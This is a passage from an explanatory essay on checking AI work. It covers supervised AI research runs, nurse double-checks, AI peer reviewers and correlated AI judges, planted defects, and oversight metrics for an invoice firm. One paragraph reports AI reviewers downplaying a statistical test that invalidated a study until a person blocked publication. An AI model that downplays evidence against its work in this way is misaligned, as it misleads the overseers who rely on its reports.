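At least 35 percent of the supervised runs had a serious flaw, more than twice the headline figure. The share could be as high as 74 percent if no run had more than one kind of flaw, but it is probably much closer to 35 percent, because the flaws in the unsupervised runs overlapped almost completely. The rule therefore exaggerates the benefit of supervision. Without it, supervision cut flawed studies by about half at best, instead of by more than three quarters. The supervised runs still did much better on all three ratings, so the rule doesn't account for the whole benefit.

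The rule also doesn't account for the research lost when a person stops a study. Someone who refused every study and named a flaw each time would have almost no failures but would produce no research. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent on their decisions, so we can't calculate how much time it took to prevent each failure.

Another 80 runs tested fixed code and human decisions separately and together. Of the 20 runs in each condition, 4 failed with both measures, 7 with fixed code alone, 9 with human decisions alone, and 14 with neither. The two conditions without human decisions give the cleanest comparison because the scoring rule could not affect them. Failures in those conditions were half as common with fixed code. If fixed code made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance in about one experiment in 18, so the evidence is suggestive but not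 firm.

These measures can work together. In one case, the agents wanted to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The AI reviewers at first downplayed this result, but a person eventually refused to publish the study.

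### A second check that starts from the source

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 got an independent one. Another 3,296 got a *primed* check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The rest got an incomplete check or none.

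Double-checking made no clear difference to errors where the hospital required it (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The odds of an error were 29 percent lower when nurses chose to double-check without being required to (confidence interval 5 to 46 percent). The two intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that voluntary checks work better than compulsory ones. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well independent checking works. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

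Other hospital research doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found three good ones, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. Most of the 13 didn't report whether the checks were independent. The case for working from the source therefore relies more on the experiments described earlier, in which people made worse judgments after seeing a wrong AI suggestion.

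The invoice firm could make its existing check more independent without hiring anyone. The approval screen could hide the AI system's account number and amount until the clerk has typed both from the original invoice. The software could then compare the two versions. A wrong number would get through only if the clerk and the AI system made the same mistake or the clerk resolved the mismatch wrongly. If the typing took half a minute, it would add about eight hours a week, compared with 38 for the second clerk. The check would cover only the two fields that determine who gets the money and how much.

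### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer costs far less per draft than a person. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested such reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, some made by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. A first set of errors was too easy to find, so Litvak made them subtler. Of the 11 AI systems and settings in the results, the best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together they found 93.

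All seven errors that no system found were deletions. One paper, for example, was missing its statement that it reported all measures and all excluded data. At the invoice firm, a missing discount line would be similarly hard to notice from the AI system's record alone, but a clerk with the original invoice would have a much better chance of noticing it.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors. Some of its other comments may also have been correct, since the papers had flaws of their own. The model cost about 4 cents per planted error found, but if a person needed a minute to assess each comment, that would add about seven minutes per planted error found. An AI model also decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

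The finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, which Gusev and Bernal Neira cited, seems to contradict the benefit of combining systems. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then calculated the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

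effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more similar judges could never raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the pairs. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model.

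Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, and Kohli's models are no longer the newest. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in stronger models, which judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six strong and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker judges.

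Litvak's and Kohli's results are more consistent than they appear. Kohli's judges needed a majority to get an item right, while in Litvak's test only one system had to find an error. Litvak's systems also tended to miss the same errors. If the 11 systems had been independent, together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors. Two independent reviewers as good as the best system would have found about 92, so by this rough measure the 11 systems were also equivalent to only about two independent reviewers.

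Acting on a finding from any one reviewer also means acting on every reviewer's false alarms. Suppose the invoice firm uses two independent AI reviewers that each find 60 percent of the wrong payments and wrongly flag 5 percent of the 815 good ones. If either can stop a payment, together they find 84 percent of the wrong payments but also stop about 79 good ones. If both must agree, they stop about two good payments but find only 36 percent of the wrong ones.

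### Sending uncertain cases to people

Disagreement among AI reviewers can also help people decide which outputs to check. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time.

Suppose such a signal flags 300 of the firm's 1,000 invoices, including 150 of the 185 wrong payments. The clerk spends five minutes on each flagged invoice and about 43 seconds on each of the others, so checking still takes 33 hours. The clerk then misses about 30 wrong payments instead of 56, according to the formula used for the 80 percent row.

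If the flags were no better than random, however, the same division of time would leave 87 escapes, because most of the wrong payments would get only a glance. Before relying on a signal, the firm should thoroughly check a random sample of unflagged invoices to see how many are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest AI models were poor at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model's stated confidence may not be a good enough signal.

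### Smaller batches and a way back

Other measures don't change the number of random errors that get through, but they limit the damage from a fault that affects many items at once. If the firm pays all 1,000 invoices on Friday, a new fault that affects 5 percent of them can cause 50 wrong payments before anyone notices. If it pays 200 a day and compares each day's payments with the original invoices before the next run, the same fault causes ten wrong payments before the first check.

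The evidence for small batches comes mostly from software. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, reviewed technology changes at financial firms in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6 percent of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major changes. *FCA publishes technology change management review* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2021) reports that people at the firms blamed how complex major changes were and how hard they were to break into smaller parts.

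Splitting a change doesn't necessarily prevent incidents. If a firm divided a major change into three parts, each with the average risk of 1.6 percent, the chance of at least one incident would rise from 3.8 to 4.7 percent. But each incident would probably be smaller and easier to trace. Financial Institutions News says firms that frequently released changes had better results. These firms also had large budgets and modern systems, so frequent releases may not have been the cause.

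*Gradual release* applies the same idea to a new version of the AI system. The firm could try the new version on 100 invoices and compare every result with the original. A new fault that affects 2 percent of invoices has an 87 percent chance of appearing at least once in the trial, but a fault that affects one invoice in 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance. The firm therefore needs to be able to switch back to the old version long after the trial.

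Switching back repairs the software but doesn't recover money already sent to a stranger, so the firm needs to add a delay before it sends the money. It could hold every payment to a new or changed bank account for two days and phone the supplier on a number it already had. It could also send €1 first and ask the supplier to confirm receipt. Either check would add little work because few accounts change in a given week.

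### Compulsory sign-off by a senior person

After a serious failure, a company may require a senior person's signature, as Amazon reportedly did for some AI-assisted changes. An experienced manager can catch errors that a clerk or a fixed rule would miss, such as an order from a supplier the firm had decided to drop, or a price far from the market rate. But the manager won't notice a wrong digit in an account number without opening the original invoice.

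At many of the financial firms the FCA reviewed, boards had to approve technology changes. They approved more than 90 percent of the major changes in the review, and some boards had never rejected one. The FCA questioned the boards' effectiveness, but a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that they were ineffective. Only 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, so a board with perfect foresight would have approved about 96 percent of them. But a board that rejects nothing can prevent incidents only if it improves the plans it approves, or if people prepare more carefully because they know it will review their work.

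DORA's *Streamlining change approval* provides stronger evidence against approval boards. DORA found no link between formal approval from outside the team and fewer failed changes, but it found that heavy approval processes were associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. It recommends review by a colleague plus continuous automated testing. These findings are correlations, and companies with riskier systems may choose stricter approval, which would make the approval look less effective than it is.

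If a manager at the invoice firm had only five hours a week to check payments, he would do better to spend ten minutes on each of the 30 with the most at stake than 18 seconds on every one. Spending two minutes on every payment would take 33 hours a week. His time is probably already short, since checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. In a survey of 637 scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output.

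Adding a second signature can let more defects through. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that two people who share a check may each leave responsibility to the other. Suppose the clerk relaxes because the manager signs after her, and her catch rate falls from 70 to 50 percent. If he catches a fifth of the defects she misses, 74 escape each week, compared with 56 when she checked alone.

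Sign-off merely shifts the blame when the signer has no time to open the originals or can't refuse without getting into trouble. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes something similar among nurses, who satisfied a two-signature rule with primed checks that the researchers call "performative at best". Some of the interviews suggested that the rule served the organisation's need for control more than the nurses' concerns. One nurse said her organisation had refused to drop the rule for oral medicines, although no law required it.

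Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations, with enough staff to do them properly. In the social science experiment, people approved the question and the method before they saw the results, when changing course still took little work. This suggests that a senior person's attention is most useful at that stage. The invoice firm's manager could similarly approve the rules for booking repairs once, instead of signing every repair bill.

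### Planting defects to measure the catch rate

The firm needs to know how many defects its reviewers miss to tell whether any of these measures works. It can find out by adding ten fake payments with known errors to the clerk's queue each week, blocking them from reaching the bank, and counting how many she finds.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many defects escape. If she corrects 130 real defects in a week and finds 70 percent of the planted ones, there were probably about 186 real defects, of which 56 escaped. The estimate is rough at first. If she has found 35 of 50 planted defects after five weeks, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent, which would mean about 30 to 100 escapes a week. After 20 weeks and 200 planted defects, the range for the catch rate would narrow to 63 to 76 percent.

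The firm should report the results by type of error, because an average can hide a type that people often miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with planted hazards, staff identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards. But only 55 percent noticed the patient's documented allergy, and only 63 percent noticed an expired drug. They knew it was an exercise, so they may have been more alert than usual. The clerk should know that the firm plants defects, but not which payments contain them.

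Planted defects give a misleading catch rate if they are easier or harder to spot than real ones. Litvak warns that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, and the same is true of most office work. The firm could plant copies of errors it once missed and later found, though this would leave out the kinds it has never discovered. The clerk may also start looking for the planted defects instead of the real ones if the score affects her pay, so the firm should use the results mainly to decide how much time and help she needs. Regular planted defects also make errors less rare, which may help her stay alert.

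### Which numbers to track

A change in the number of corrections is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the clerk's corrections fall from 130 to 80 a week. Either the AI system's steps have improved to 97 percent accuracy and 34 defects escape, or her catch rate has fallen to 43 percent and 105 escape. The firm can tell which has happened from her catch rate on planted defects.

Escapes per finished item is the most direct measure of end-to-end reliability. The firm can estimate it by carefully comparing a random sample of 100 approved payments with the original invoices each week. At the current rate it would find five or six wrong payments, and the work would take about seven hours at four minutes per payment. The sample also provides a check on the planted defects, which are probably unrealistic if the two methods give very different estimates.

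The equivalent measure for changes to the AI system or its software is the change fail rate described earlier. The firm should also count the good payments that each check stops, because a clerk who gets mostly false alarms will learn to dismiss the alarms.

The time to reverse a mistake includes both the time to notice it and the time to correct its effects. When the firm recorded the wrong price of €11, correcting the record took a minute, but noticing the error took two months. If that price affected ten invoices a week, the firm would have had about 80 to correct, compared with ten if it had noticed within a week. The firm should therefore measure the time from when the mistake happens until it has corrected the budgets and quotations that used the wrong price.
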